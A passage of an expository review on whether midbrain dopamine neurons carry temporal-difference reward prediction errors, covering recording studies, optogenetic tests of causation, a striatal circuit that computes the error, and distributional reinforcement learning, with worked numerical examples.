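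Niv, Duff and Dayan (2005), in *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning*, offered a different explanation. Dopamine neurons fire slowly at rest, so their firing rate can rise much further than it can fall. A positive error therefore changes the rate more than a negative error of the same size. When rewards are uncertain, the errors never stop. Suppose the value just before the outcome is 0.5 and the learning rate α is 0.1. If juice comes, that value rises to 0.55, which produces a positive error of 0.05 one moment before the outcome on the next trial. If no juice comes, the next trial has a small negative error instead. The true errors average out to zero, but the recorded ones do not, because the dips in firing are too shallow to cancel the bursts. The errors get smaller with each step back from the outcome, so the average firing rate over many trials rises towards the outcome.

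If the neurons signal uncertainty, the rise should appear within each trial. If Niv and colleagues are right, single trials should contain scattered small bursts and dips, and the rise should appear only in the average across trials. Their account has the advantage of adding only one fact about the neurons to the TD rule, and everybody accepts that fact.

### Reward history and the weak negative signal

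Bayer and Glimcher (2005), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Encode a Quantitative Reward Prediction Error Signal*, asked which calculation on past rewards best predicts a neuron's firing. Two rhesus monkeys watched a central light and chose when, within four seconds, to move their eyes to a second light. They earned water only if they moved within an unmarked time window, and later movements within it earned more, from 0.2 millilitres at the start up to 0.28. The window shifted without warning roughly every hundred trials, so the monkeys' rewards kept changing. The researchers recorded 81 neurons and analysed the 50 for which they had at least 100 trials.

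They then fitted the firing just after each outcome to the present reward and the ten before it. The fit gave each reward its own weight and assumed only that the effects add up. A learner that keeps a running estimate of reward would produce a definite pattern of weights. With a learning rate of 0.7 its error would be

δ = R(now) − 0.7 R(last) − 0.21 R(two ago) − 0.063 R(three ago) − …

The rule predicts one large positive weight, followed by negative weights that shrink by a constant factor. The fitted weights looked much like this, and a learning rate of 0.7 matched them best. Reward history had a significant effect in 44 of the 50 neurons. On average, it accounted for only 29 per cent of the trial-to-trial variation in a neuron's firing.

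The pattern held only for outcomes that were better than expected. When the reward was well below the running estimate, the neurons fell silent regardless of how far below it was. On trials when firing was below its resting rate, the fitted rewards explained 3 per cent of the variation, against 16 per cent on the other trials. This isn't surprising, because a neuron at its resting rate of about five impulses a second produces less than one impulse in the 150 milliseconds over which the researchers counted.

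Bayer and Glimcher give two reasons for caution. Most of their negative errors came from trials with no water at all, so they had little data on rewards that were only smaller than expected. A neuron could also signal a larger negative error by pausing for longer, which a spike count over a fixed 150 milliseconds would miss. They also raise the possibility that another chemical messenger, serotonin, signals negative errors.

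A lopsided signal like this might still be good enough for learning. In *An Imperfect Dopaminergic Error Signal Can Drive Temporal-Difference Learning*, Potjans, Diesmann and Morrison (2011) simulated a network of neurons with a realistic dopamine signal. The network learned a task with occasional rewards as fast as the standard TD method, but did worse when the task also included punishments and failed when there were only punishments. Animals are not poor at learning from loss, which suggests that dopamine is not the brain's only teaching signal.

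Bayer and Glimcher's result is not specific to TD learning either. Their equation compares a reward with an average of earlier rewards and has no term for the next prediction. The neurons also fired at a tone that started each trial. TD learning predicts a larger burst at the tone when recent rewards had been good, but the burst did not grow. The researchers suggest that the trials followed one another so regularly that the tone was no longer surprising.

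The 2013 review *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a more direct test of the missing term, in which monkeys worked through a sequence of stages and could expect more than one future reward. The chance of reward rose towards the end of the sequence, so the discounted sum of future reward was highest in the middle. The neurons' responses closely followed the difference between that sum and the earlier prediction of it. The review calls this the most complete match between dopamine responses and the TD model up to that time.

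### Identifying the cells

An electrode picks up impulses from whatever cell is nearby, so researchers have to infer which cells are dopamine neurons. Waelti and colleagues looked for unusually long impulses at low rates, then tested only the neurons that fired in response to unexpected juice, which they estimated to be 75 to 80 per cent of the dopamine population. One of Bayer and Glimcher's three criteria was also a response to unexpected water or juice. Selecting neurons this way guarantees part of the result, that dopamine neurons respond to unexpected rewards. The 2003 experiment avoided this by identifying neurons only by the shape and rate of their impulses, and many of those neurons had little response of any kind.

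Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard later found a better way of identifying the cells, in mice. The researchers gave only dopamine neurons a protein that makes them fire when light falls on them, then recorded from the VTA through electrodes attached to a thin optical fibre. They counted a cell as a dopamine neuron if it fired within a few milliseconds of each flash, regardless of how it responded to reward. The cells identified optogenetically fired in response to odours that predicted water and fired less for expected water than for unexpected water, and their firing dipped when expected water failed to come. The main pattern therefore does not depend on choosing cells that show it.

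Dopamine neurons are less uniform than the 1997 article suggested. Matsumoto and Hikosaka (2009), in *Two types of dopamine neuron distinctly convey positive and negative motivational signals*, gave monkeys cues for either a drop of liquid or a puff of air in the face. Some dopamine neurons fired more at the cue for liquid and less at the cue for the air puff, as expected if they signal value. A larger number fired more at both cues. A single reward prediction error could not explain those neurons, since a cue for an air puff predicts a worse outcome and should reduce firing. Neurons that do fit the reward pattern also seem to differ in how optimistic their predictions are, which has led to a separate theory.

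### Does the error travel backwards?

In the simplest TD model, the error moves step by step from the reward to the cue during learning. The recordings that Schultz and colleagues reviewed showed the dopamine burst at the reward before learning and at the cue after learning, but the steps in between came from their simulation.

A worked example shows how strange this shift should look in a recording. Suppose a reward of 1 follows the start of a cue after a wait of ten moments. Every value starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The errors within a trial always add up to 1, and the table shows how much of this total falls at the cue, during the wait and at the reward. The first version of the model has no eligibility traces (λ = 0). The second has full traces (λ = 1), so an error corrects the values of all earlier moments in the trial equally.

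| Trial | No traces: cue | No traces: wait | No traces: reward | Full traces: cue | Full traces: wait | Full traces: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 51 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Without eligibility traces, there is a long stretch of training in which the response to the reward has gone and the response to the cue has hardly begun. On trial 51, nearly all the prediction error falls between the cue and the reward. With full traces, the response to the cue grows as the response to the reward shrinks, so for a time both are present, and no error moves through the interval between them.

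Pan, Schmidt and colleagues (2005), in *Dopamine Cells Respond to Predicted Events during Classical Conditioning*, recorded from single dopamine cells in awake rats to see which of these happens. Cells that had started to fire at the cue still fired at the reward, at least early in training. Of the TD model settings they tried, only long-lasting traces combined with a low learning rate reproduced this, so they kept TD learning but gave up its simplest version.

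Separate evidence suggests that synapses in the striatum have something like an eligibility trace. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (2018), a review, describes an experiment on the spines of medium spiny neurons. The experimenters activated a spine and made its neuron fire, then stimulated dopamine fibres after various delays. The spine grew only if the dopamine came within a couple of seconds. Some record of the synapse's recent activity must have lasted that long, as a trace would. This makes Pan and colleagues' explanation more plausible, but it does not show that traces produced the firing they recorded.

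Amo, Matias and colleagues (2022), in *A gradual temporal shift of dopamine responses*, did report the gradual movement. They trained mice with a cue followed, after a delay, by a reward, and measured both the activity of dopamine cells and the release of dopamine in the ventral striatum. In both measurements, the response moved back over many trials from the time of the reward to the time of the cue.

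Others may have missed the shift partly because the error is spread thinly as it moves back. In the example, no single moment of the wait has an error above 0.2 on trial 51. A bump that small and wide is easy to lose in the noise of a single cell, especially if the experimenter records from a different cell each day. *A gradual backward shift of dopamine responses during associative learning*, an earlier version of the work by Amo, Yamanaka and colleagues, claims only to demonstrate conditions in which such a shift can be detected. That claim is more careful, because the rats' results still need an explanation.

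TD learning can accommodate both sets of results, since intermediate values of λ produce some of each pattern. But because a larger λ can explain the absence of a gradual shift, this experiment could never have counted heavily against the theory. Finding a gradual shift is still good evidence that the brain updates its predictions using later ones, because a response in the middle of an empty wait is surprising and the Rescorla-Wagner rule cannot explain it.

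Recordings from dopamine fibres in mice, reported in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling* (2017), are harder to reconcile with the rule. In the ventral striatum, the response to an expected reward fell within a single session, as the mice began to lick in anticipation. The response to the odour that predicted the reward took weeks of training to reach full size, though the mice evidently predicted the reward long before then. In the version of TD with full traces, the two responses should change together because one value controls both. The version without traces allows a lag, but only if the missing error appears between the cue and the reward. The study concludes that simple TD models do not easily explain the timing.

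### Slow ramps and the teleport test

Dopamine release often follows the pattern of the TD error. *Tamping Ramping* (2015) cites measurements in the nucleus accumbens in which the rise in dopamine moved from the reward to the cue with training. But when rats run through a maze towards food, dopamine can climb slowly all the way to the goal. Some researchers concluded that this ramp signals value itself, meaning how good the present situation is. Some also proposed that the striatum produces it locally, without a matching change in dopamine cell firing.

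A dopamine ramp alone cannot show whether dopamine signals value or TD error, because both can ramp. Suppose an animal's values at four successive positions are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with no discounting. The value rises at each step, and so does the error, from 0.1 to 0.2 to 0.4. Now suppose the animal jumps straight from the first position to the last. If dopamine signals value, it should rise from 0.1 to 0.8 and stay high. If dopamine signals the TD error, it should show a brief burst of 0.7 at the jump and then fall back.

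Kim, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *A unified framework for dopamine signals across timescales*, ran this test on mice moving through a virtual scene towards a reward. On some trials they teleported the mice forward, and dopamine activity rose in a brief burst, as a prediction error would. They also found the ramp at every stage they measured, from the firing of the cells to the activity of their fibres and the amount of dopamine in the striatum, which counts against the idea that ramps arise only in the striatum. They concluded that dopamine neurons respond to the change in value from moment to moment, and that a scene showing the reward getting steadily closer is enough to produce a ramp.

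This is the clearest evidence that the neurons' activity reflects the difference γV(t+1) − V(t), the part of the TD error that the Rescorla-Wagner rule lacks. But a fully trained TD learner should not produce a ramp. In the example above, the reward is certain and there is no discounting, so the correct value is 1 at every position and the error before the reward is 0. With discounting, the correct values rise towards the reward, but multiplying by γ cancels the rise, so the error is still 0. TD learning produces a ramp only if the animal's values rise more steeply than the correct ones, even after long training. Modellers can arrange this, usually through the state representation, but it is another assumption that they added after seeing the data.

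### What a matching signal cannot show

Most of the monkey experiments used two animals each, but their results agree with one another and with later work in rodents. Identifying cells by light also removes the main doubt about whether the recorded cells were dopamine neurons. It is reasonable to accept that many midbrain dopamine neurons carry a signal close to a reward prediction error, and that this error depends on changes in prediction as well as on rewards. The evidence is weaker for negative errors as large as the rule predicts, and for any particular value of λ or state representation.

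None of this shows that the brain learns from the signal. In Bayer and Glimcher's experiment the neurons kept signalling errors, but the size of the error did not predict how the monkey would change its timing on the next trial. The monkeys seem to have followed a simple strategy, moving towards the middle of the four seconds whenever the water stopped. Firing could therefore match the error closely and still have little effect on behaviour, at least in well-trained animals.

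The match also doesn't show that the brain computes the error as an engineer's program would, by subtracting one stored value from another. In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) set out to find the mechanism behind dopamine's TD-like behaviour, which they write "remains unknown". A different calculation could give much the same firing in these tasks, and one rival theory holds that the firing reflects a calculation that works backward from a reward to its likely causes. To find out whether a burst teaches the animal anything, experimenters have to produce or prevent one artificially and see what the animal learns.

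## Does the dopamine signal cause learning, and how is it computed?

Artificial bursts and pauses in dopamine activity change what rats learn, mostly in the way the TD rule predicts. The changes can last at least a day, but they are modest, and some depend on how the researchers measured learning. How the brain computes the signal is less settled. Experiments in mice suggest that a circuit turns a prediction into something close to a TD error, apparently without training.

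### Why recordings are not enough

Some other part of the brain might detect a surprising reward, correct the animal's predictions and excite the dopamine neurons as a by-product. To rule this out, a researcher has to change the neurons' firing while keeping the reward equally surprising.

For a long time, experimenters could not control dopamine precisely enough to test whether the signal causes learning. They had known since 1954 that animals will work for electrical stimulation of certain brain regions, and later found that blocking dopamine disrupts this behavior. But a 2025 review, *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, points out that the early experiments could not single out particular cells, and that drugs act over long periods. Drugs therefore can't isolate the effect of a dopamine signal that lasts a fraction of a second.

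Optogenetics avoids both problems. *The Dopamine Prediction Error*, a 2017 review, describes the usual method. Experimenters take rats bred to make the enzyme Cre only in cells that can produce dopamine, and inject the midbrain with a virus carrying the gene for a light-sensitive protein. Only cells that contain Cre make the protein. Light then makes the dopamine neurons fire if the protein is channelrhodopsin, or silences them if it is halorhodopsin. The experimenters deliver the light through an optical fibre and can time it to a fraction of a second.

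Early experiments of this kind showed that animals seek out dopamine stimulation, but not that the stimulation acts as a prediction error, because the animals had no predictions for it to correct.

### Adding a burst where there should be none

Blocking is the cleanest test because the animal normally has no prediction error to learn from. If dopamine signals that error, artificially triggering a dopamine burst when the reward arrives should make the animal learn about the blocked cue anyway.

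Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, tried this with 28 rats. In the first 14 or 15 sessions, the rats could get sugar water from a port in the wall while a 30-second sound played. For the next four days, a flashing light accompanied the sound, but the sugar water stayed the same. In one group, dopamine neurons in the VTA had a light-sensitive protein, and 20 light pulses over one second made them fire each time the sugar water arrived. A second group got the same pulses but lacked the protein. A third had the protein but got the pulses between trials.

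A day later the researchers presented the flashing light without sugar water or stimulation. On the first presentation, the rats that had received bursts with their sugar water spent more time at the port than either control group. The timing of the bursts evidently mattered, since the third group had received equivalent stimulation and learned no more than the second.

The result is less solid than its fame suggests. Over all three presentations of the light, the difference between groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). The first presentation is a reasonable place to look for an effect, because the rats soon learn that the light brings no reward. However, in a preliminary experiment without stimulation, the same researchers found the opposite pattern, with ordinary blocking clear over three presentations (p = 0.003) but not on the first (p = 0.095). Others have since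 relied on the method. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation* (2024) used the same kind of blocking test in rats simply to check that its stimulation worked.

Steinberg and colleagues also tried to cancel a negative error. They trained 31 rats to expect sugar water after a sound, then replaced it with plain water. Control rats soon lost interest in the delivery port, but rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated as the water arrived kept coming. In a later test the researchers gave nothing after the sound, and stimulation at the usual time again kept the rats coming, though less than before. The rule can explain both results. If the rat expects a reward of 1 and gets 0, the error is −1. A dopamine burst that adds 0.7 would bring the error to −0.3, so the prediction would fall more slowly.

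### Did the burst act as an error or as a better reward?

Alternatively, the burst may have made the sugar water seem better in these experiments, and the brain then computed an ordinary error from the improved reward. If d is the effect of the burst, adding it to the reward gives (r + d) − V and adding it to the error gives (r − V) + d. These are equal, so the arithmetic can't distinguish the two readings.

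Steinberg and colleagues therefore tested whether stimulation changes the value of the reward itself. They gave rats the same sugar water in grape and tropical punch flavours and stimulated dopamine neurons while the rats drank one of them. After eight training sessions, the rats drank both flavours equally. The researchers concluded that stimulation does not make a reward more valuable. Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Dopamine and learning*, a commentary on a newer study.

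*Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016) describes monkeys that chose between two pictures. Both pictures predicted the same drink, but one also predicted stimulation of dopamine neurons. The stimulation made the monkeys value that picture more, and in one monkey, eight dopamine neurons fired more at it than at the other picture. The temporal-difference rule predicts this for a cue that comes before an artificial dopamine burst.

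But extra dopamine does not always give a cue value. In three experiments with rats, *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) found that cues followed by stimulation gained no value of their own. Instead, the rats learned which event followed which. Steinberg's rats might also have learned that the light goes with sugar water, and not simply that the light is good.

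### Imitating a disappointment

New or striking events also make dopamine neurons fire, so stimulating these neurons might cause learning by making the animal pay attention, not by signaling a prediction error. Extra attention could speed up learning, but it would not explain how a brief pause in firing could teach the animal to expect less.

Chang, Esber and colleagues (2015), in *Brief optogenetic inhibition of dopamine neurons mimics endogenous negative reward prediction errors*, tested whether a pause in dopamine firing can act as a negative error. They adapted a procedure in which two cues that each predict a full reward are presented together but followed by only one reward, which normally produces a negative error. In their version, the only source of a negative error was a brief pause in dopamine firing at the time of reward, produced with light in the rat's VTA. The pause had the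 same effect on later responding as a natural negative error.

Dips in dopamine firing are shallow, but Chang's result suggests that the brain can still learn from them. The length of the pause also seems to matter. A 2018 follow-up from the same laboratory found that brief pauses, but not prolonged ones, could turn a cue into a signal that no reward was coming.

### The burst at the cue

The experiments so far have changed dopamine at the time of the reward, when TD learning and the Rescorla-Wagner rule make the same predictions. Only TD learning requires the dopamine burst at the cue to cause learning too. That burst could instead signal the cue's value without causing learning. Maes, Sharpe and colleagues (2020), in *Causal evidence supporting the proposal that dopamine transients function as temporal difference prediction errors*, designed two experiments to test whether the burst is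 a prediction error or a value signal.

One of the two experiments used second-order conditioning, as Pavlov did with the dog and the black square. Sixteen rats first learned that a visual cue, A, predicted food. Then two new sounds, C and D, came before A, and no food followed. On trials with C, light silenced the dopamine neurons for 2.5 seconds, starting half a second before A appeared. For D, the light silenced them for just as long, but between trials. If the dopamine burst at A causes learning about whatever came before it, the rats should learn about D but not C.

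The rats did respond less to C than to D when the sounds were later played alone, with an effect size of r = 0.34, conventionally a medium effect. The researchers report p = 0.03 for this difference, which fits a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.06. A separate group of rats showed the same result, as the theory requires, and rats without the light-sensitive protein responded strongly to both sounds.

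This experiment alone can't separate the two interpretations, because the rat would learn nothing about C under either one. When C ends and A begins, the error is γV(A) − V(C). Silencing might remove the error directly, or it might remove V(A), which would leave no positive error to compute.

The other experiment used blocking in the same rats. Cue A, which already predicted food, now appeared together with a new sound, X, and food followed. Light again silenced the dopamine neurons as A began. When the food arrives, the error is 1 − V(A) − V(X). If the silencing had removed A's prediction, the food would come as a surprise and the rat would learn about X. If it had removed only the error at the start of A, the prediction would remain when the food arrived and would still block learning about X.

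| What the burst at A carries | Learning about C when light silences it | Learning about X when light silences it |
|---|---|---|
| A TD error | Reduced | Blocked as usual |
| A's predicted value | Reduced | Restored |
| Result in the rats | Reduced | Blocked as usual |

The rats responded no more to X than to Y, a sound presented with A but without silencing at its start (r = 0.009). They responded more to Z, a control sound paired with a cue that had never been followed by food (r = 0.39), so the test could detect learning. These results favour the view that the dopamine signal is a prediction error.

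The conclusion depends on finding no difference between X and Y in only 16 rats, which weakens it a little. The silencing of the dopamine neurons also ended two seconds after A began, while the sounds lasted ten seconds and the food came at the end, so a value signal that continued through the rest of the cue could have recovered in time to block X. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the initial burst is not the rat's prediction, but weaker evidence against a slower value signal somewhere in the dopamine system.

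### Does dopamine also prompt the response?

All these experiments measure learning through the animal's behaviour. The TD rule describes how values change, but not how a value leads the animal to visit the food port. Most researchers assume that a higher value produces more responding, and that dopamine affects behaviour only by changing the value.

Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) question this in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. From an analysis of data and computer models, they conclude that a phasic dopamine response affects the conditioned response directly as well as through learning. In their model, the reward prediction error has both effects. Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) go further. They measured small movements in mice and found dopamine neurons tuned to the force of forward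 or backward movement, whether or not the mice were learning or could predict a reward.

If Hennig and colleagues are right, behaviour during stimulation is a poor measure of learning, because an artificial burst might prompt the animal to act immediately. This may explain part of the effect in Steinberg's plain-water test. With the light on, the stimulated rats spent far more time at the port than the controls (p < 0.001). The next day, without stimulation, the only difference was that they reached the port faster (p = 0.019). In the test with no reward, however, the stimulated rats still spent more time at the port and reached it faster a day later.

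Tests done after the light is turned off give safer evidence, and the main results for blocking and second-order conditioning come from such tests. Even in these tests, responding may not measure value alone, because a cue that has gained value will produce its own dopamine burst, which may help drive the response. But the cue could produce that burst only if training had changed something in the brain. A signal that only controlled movement from moment to moment would have no effect the next day. So the stimulation experiments still support a teaching role for dopamine, but the size of a response is a less exact measure of how much the animal learned.

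### From a prediction to a difference

If dopamine carries an error, some part of the brain has to compute it. Eshel, Bukwich and colleagues (2015), in *Arithmetic and local circuitry underlying dopamine prediction errors*, found that dopamine neurons in mice subtract expected reward from actual reward, and that neighbouring inhibitory cells in the VTA contribute to the subtraction. This explains why dopamine neurons respond weakly to an expected reward, but not how the brain compares one prediction with the next, as a temporal-difference error requires.

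Campbell and colleagues, in Naoshige Uchida's laboratory, looked for this step in the loop between dopamine neurons and the lateral nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. Natural rewards set off learning all over the brain, so the researchers replaced them with light. Mice smelled one of two odours, and after one of them, light usually made dopamine fibres in the accumbens release about as much dopamine as a drop of water would. Over many sessions, dopamine began to rise at that odour, to rise less at the stimulation itself, and to dip when the expected stimulation was left out.

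These are the usual signs of a TD error, and they appeared without any natural reward after the odour. But the rise and the dip were only about 5 per cent as large as the response to unexpected water. Campbell and colleagues suggest that their stimulation, limited to a small area on one side of the brain, was too weak, or that natural rewards provide something that light does not. Their result also contradicts an earlier report.

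Training also strengthened the response of the striatum's D1 neurons to the predictive odour, but not the response of its D2 neurons. The D1 neurons did not respond to the dopamine itself, so their activity resembled a stored value, or prediction of what was coming.

The researchers then replaced the learned value signal with an artificial one. In mice that had never had the odour training, they used light to activate D1 neurons in various patterns and measured how the dopamine neurons responded. The D1 neurons' activity followed the light closely. The dopamine neurons fired a burst when the stimulation began and dipped when it stopped. When the stimulation rose slowly and then ended abruptly, the dopamine neurons responded weakly to the rise and dipped sharply at the end.

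Suppose D1 activity stands for value, goes from 0 to 1, stays there and returns to 0, with no reward at any time. The TD error at each one-second step is γV(t+1) − V(t):

| Change in value | Error if γ = 1 | Error if γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Stays at 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| From 1 to 0 | −1 | −1 |

Under steady stimulation, dopamine fell below its resting level, and fell further when the stimulation was stronger, as expected if the error includes discounting. Without discounting, the error is just the change in value, so dopamine should have stayed at its resting level. A model with discounting also predicted new data better than one that computed only the rate of change, and more complicated models did no better than the discounting model.

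The circuit seems to do this by responding to the same input twice. D1 activity first excites the dopamine neurons, with a peak after 50 to 100 milliseconds, and then inhibits them. At any moment, the excitation reflects the D1 neurons' most recent activity and the inhibition reflects their slightly earlier activity, so the sum is roughly the current prediction minus the previous one. If the inhibition is stronger than the excitation, a steady prediction pushes dopamine below its resting level, as the discounted rule requires. The relative strength of the two would then set γ.

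Campbell and colleagues estimate the discount factor γ at 0.53 per second from the responses of dopamine neurons. An earlier study of mice waiting for rewards found 0.56, but another group found about 0.9. A reward five seconds away would keep 59 per cent of its value at 0.9, but only about 4 per cent at 0.53. Campbell and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that dopamine neurons with different discount factors might together produce the pattern psychologists see in behaviour, where value drops steeply at first and then more slowly.

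The initial excitation is odd, because D1 neurons inhibit the cells they contact and some of them contact the VTA directly. Campbell and colleagues think that D1 neurons first silence other inhibitory cells that restrain the dopamine neurons. A second, slower route could supply the inhibition. Another recent study found that D1 neurons excite or inhibit dopamine neurons overall depending on where they send their fibres, which is consistent with this explanation. But nobody has yet shown that two such routes produce the difference.

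The researchers tested whether the same loop works with ordinary rewards by injecting a drug to silence neurons in the accumbens of mice trained to expect water after an odour. Dopamine neurons then responded less to the odour and much more to the expected water, as if the prediction had weakened. Their response to unexpected water did not change. D1 neurons in two parts of the dorsal striatum had the same two-phase effect on dopamine.

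Campbell and colleagues call the circuit "hardwired" because it worked before any odour training. If they are right, evolution built the subtraction into the connections, and an animal can learn from errors without first learning how to compute them. But the mice were adults with months of ordinary experience, so the experiment can't show that the circuit worked this way from birth.

Mesa (2026), in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*, asked three neuroscientists outside the project about the work. Nathaniel Daw of Princeton admired it but said it is still unclear how the brain determines what a reward is worth, where the dopamine error goes, and how different regions use it. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed the rival model ANCCR, said the results do not "totally rule out" his account, which also compares the present state with the previous one. In June 2026, Mesa described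 the results as unpublished, and the Uchida laboratory's page for Campbell and colleagues still lists the work as a 2025 preprint.

Kauê Costa of the University of Alabama at Birmingham objected that the mice were awake, so other brain regions could have contributed even though the researchers stimulated only one pathway. Some mice moved their faces more after the predictive odour, but the change in dopamine also appeared in mice whose movements did not change. Costa would like to see the stimulation alter the animals' choices.

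## Do dopamine neurons learn an average or a whole distribution?

Ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning gives each state one value, the average of the rewards that might follow. Since 2020, several groups have reported that dopamine neurons in mice carry information about more than the average. Different neurons seem to compare the same reward with different predictions, some above the average and some below it, and researchers can roughly reconstruct the range of likely rewards from the neurons' combined activity. There is good evidence that the neurons differ, but it is less certain that they differ for the reason the machine-learning theory gives, because most of the tests used a few dozen cells.

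### What an average leaves out

Suppose one cue always brings a reward of 5, and another brings 0 or 10 with equal chance. Both have a value of 5, so a TD learner can't tell from the values alone which cue is the gamble. Distributional reinforcement learning can distinguish them because it learns how likely each amount of future reward is.

*A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and Munos, 2017) popularized the method. Its program, C51, assigned probabilities to 51 possible totals of future reward and scored far higher on many Atari 2600 games than a program that learned only averages. Later that year, *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) described a different way to learn the distribution, which beat C51 on the same games.

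The gains were puzzling because these programs still chose actions by their average predicted reward. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), there was little theory to explain the gains, and nearly all the evidence came from programs that used large neural networks.

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), who brought the idea to neuroscience in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, offered an explanation for why learning a distribution helps. They trained an ordinary TD program and a distributional one to predict the reward that followed a picture of a dog or a bird. After a dog the reward was −1 or 3 with equal chance, and after a bird it was always 1. Because the averages are the same, the ordinary program could predict them without telling dogs from birds, and only the distributional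 program learned to tell them apart. After 1,000 rounds, dogs began to bring 3 every time, and the distributional program adjusted much faster. Its advantage mostly disappeared when the animals were replaced with aeroplanes and ships at the same moment. So the main benefit seems to be that learning a distribution makes a network learn more about what it sees.

An animal could also use the distribution to make choices. A rat that will starve without a large meal should take the gamble on 10, and a rat that needs only 4 should take the certain 5.

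### Optimistic and pessimistic predictions

The version of the algorithm that Dabney and colleagues applied to the brain needs only a small change to the TD rule. The learner keeps many predictions for each state, and each prediction has two learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones:

δᵢ(t) = r(t) + γVⱼ(t+1) − Vᵢ(t)

Vᵢ(t) ← Vᵢ(t) + αᵢ⁺δᵢ(t) if the error is positive

Vᵢ(t) ← Vᵢ(t) + αᵢ⁻δᵢ(t) if the error is zero or negative

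The index i labels one of the many predictions, and Vⱼ(t+1) is a prediction picked at random from the next state's set. If each prediction has equal learning rates for positive and negative errors, they all settle at the average, as in ordinary TD learning.

Suppose the reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance and nothing follows it, and the learning rate is α⁺ = 0.3 for positive errors and α⁻ = 0.1 for negative errors. When the prediction is 5, a reward of 10 raises it by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so on average it rises. At 7.5, a reward of 10 raises it by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75 and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.1 × 7.5 = 0.75. These changes cancel, so the prediction settles around 7.5. A prediction with equal learning rates settles around 5, and one that gives negative errors three times the weight of positive errors settles around 2.5.

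| Weight on positive and negative errors | Reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance | Reward is always 5 | Error if a reward of 6 follows the gamble's cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 7.5 | 5 | −1.5 |
| Equal | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.5 | 5 | 3.5 |

The predictions agree when the reward is certain and spread out when it is not, so the set distinguishes the two cues. Dabney and colleagues call predictions above the average optimistic and those below it pessimistic. An optimistic prediction still lies within the range of what can happen. The last column shows the pattern to look for in the brain, where the same reward should make some dopamine neurons fire more and others fire less.

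This rule differs slightly from the one engineers had used for video games. In its simplest form, the 2017 quantile method uses only the sign of each error, so all positive errors move a prediction by one fixed amount and all negative errors by another. With weights of 3 for positive errors and 1 for negative errors, a prediction settles at the upper quartile, the amount that three-quarters of outcomes do not exceed. In the example, it would climb to 10. Dabney and colleagues thought it implausible that a neuron signals only the sign of an error, so they made the size of each error count too. Statisticians call the values where predictions settle under this version expectiles.

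### Seven sizes of reward

Dabney, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, and his colleagues reanalysed existing recordings from Naoshige Uchida's laboratory at Harvard, made to study how dopamine neurons subtract expected reward from actual reward. In one task, mice received 0.1, 0.3, 1.2, 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 microlitres of water, chosen at random. On half of the rewarded trials, an odour signalled that water was coming, but not how much. The recordings covered 40 dopamine neurons, which the researchers had identified with light. The article lists the cells for five mice but elsewhere gives the number of mice as six.

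For each neuron they estimated the reversal point, the reward size at which the cell neither raises nor lowers its firing. Some neurons reversed between the two smallest rewards and others between the two largest, whereas all should reverse at the same size if they compare the reward with the same average. A reward of 5 microlitres made 13 of the 40 cells fire significantly more than their resting rate and 10 fire significantly less. The same split appeared in the mouse with the most recorded cells, where six of 16 fired more and five fired less.

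In the theory, a cell is optimistic because it responds more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, so a spread of reversal points alone would be weak support. To test this explanation, Dabney and colleagues fitted one straight line to each cell's responses above its reversal point and another to those below. From the two slopes they calculated α⁺/(α⁺ + α⁻), which is 0.75 for the most optimistic prediction in the example. This ratio averaged 0.48 across the cells, and cells with a higher ratio tended to have higher reversal points (p = 0.00008). They took the slopes from one half of the trials and the reversal points from the other half, so that a chance fluctuation in one set of data could not produce the correlation.

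The second task tested the response to cues. Three odours signalled a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of water. If the water counts as 10, the rule with unequal learning rates gives these predictions:

| Weight on positive and negative errors | 10 per cent cue | 50 per cent cue | 90 per cent cue | Position of the 50 per cent cue between the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 9.6 | 70 per cent of the way up |
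| Equal | 1 | 5 | 9 | Halfway |
| 1 to 3 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 30 per cent of the way up |

Optimistic neurons should therefore respond to the 50 per cent cue almost as they do to the 90 per cent cue, and pessimistic neurons almost as they do to the 10 per cent cue. Of 31 dopamine neurons, ten were significantly optimistic and nine significantly pessimistic. Chance alone would produce about three in total. Neighbouring inhibitory cells, which Eshel and colleagues had linked to the subtraction, showed the same mixture; in one mouse, 12 of 36 were optimistic and 11 pessimistic.

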